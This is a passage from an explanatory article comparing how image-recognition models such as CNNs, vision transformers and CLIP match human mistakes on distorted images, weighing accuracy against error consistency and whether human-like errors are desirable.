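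Accuracy may also partly explain why the order of CNNs and transformers changes. Xu and colleagues note that transformers often had higher accuracy than other models on mildly distorted images while agreeing least with people, and a model more accurate than people can't fully match their mistakes. CNNs have the opposite problem on strongly distorted images, where their accuracy can fall far below people's. Sorting images by human difficulty makes the distortions comparable but doesn't remove these differences in accuracy.

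The ranking also can't show why vision-language models did best. They trained on web images with captions, while all the CNNs and most of the transformers trained on ImageNet, so their advantage could come from the data, the captions or both. The transformer group includes EfficientNet, which is a CNN. Xu and colleagues suggest that knowledge from language guides vision-language models towards human-like confusions, but did not test this.

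### A remaining gap or recognition by other means

Geirhos and colleagues treat the difference in mistakes as a gap that machines haven't closed, one reason they called the 2021 results only a "partial success". Li and colleagues see it as a sign that the best models have moved beyond human vision. They suggest that these models combine many cues, probably including the background, and that better scores now indicate vision that is "super-human (in other words, less human-like)".

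Many models seem to recognize objects differently from people, whether or not they are better at it. Being better than people isn't the only reason for low error consistency, because models that are no better also agree with people less than people agree with each other. CLIP's average accuracy is about the same as people's, and its error consistency with them is 0.28. ResNet-50 is much less accurate than people and scores 0.21. Differences in accuracy at individual distortion levels don't seem large enough to explain this. CLIP was typically about 15 points above or below an observer, and for a person at 65% and a model at 80%, error consistency could still be as high as 0.63.

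A model that is more accurate than people can have low error consistency with them and still have nothing to fix. On images that people get wrong, it can match their mistakes only by giving up correct answers, and a perfect model would have an error consistency of 0. Accuracy and error consistency therefore conflict on the datasets where models have overtaken people, so low error consistency on these datasets is poor evidence that people still recognize distorted images better.

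How much people agree with each other in their mistakes may depend partly on the experiment. All the observers saw each image at the same size for 200 milliseconds, and shared limits on what they could make out would lead to shared mistakes. The blurring experiment by Wolff and colleagues fits this idea, since the blur that made OpenCLIP's mistakes most like people's also lowered its accuracy to the human level. With more time, people might make fewer mistakes and agree less on the ones that remain.

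Which goal matters depends on how the model will be used. A model meant to explain human vision needs to reproduce its failures as well as its successes. Xu and colleagues argue that human-like mistakes also help in practical use, because they make a model easier to predict and trust. But Geirhos and colleagues noted in 2020 that combining several models works better when their mistakes are independent, and the same should apply to a person working with a model. In the example with 100 images, the person and the model were both wrong on 11. If their mistakes had been independent, both would have been wrong on only 6, and each could have caught more of the other's errors.
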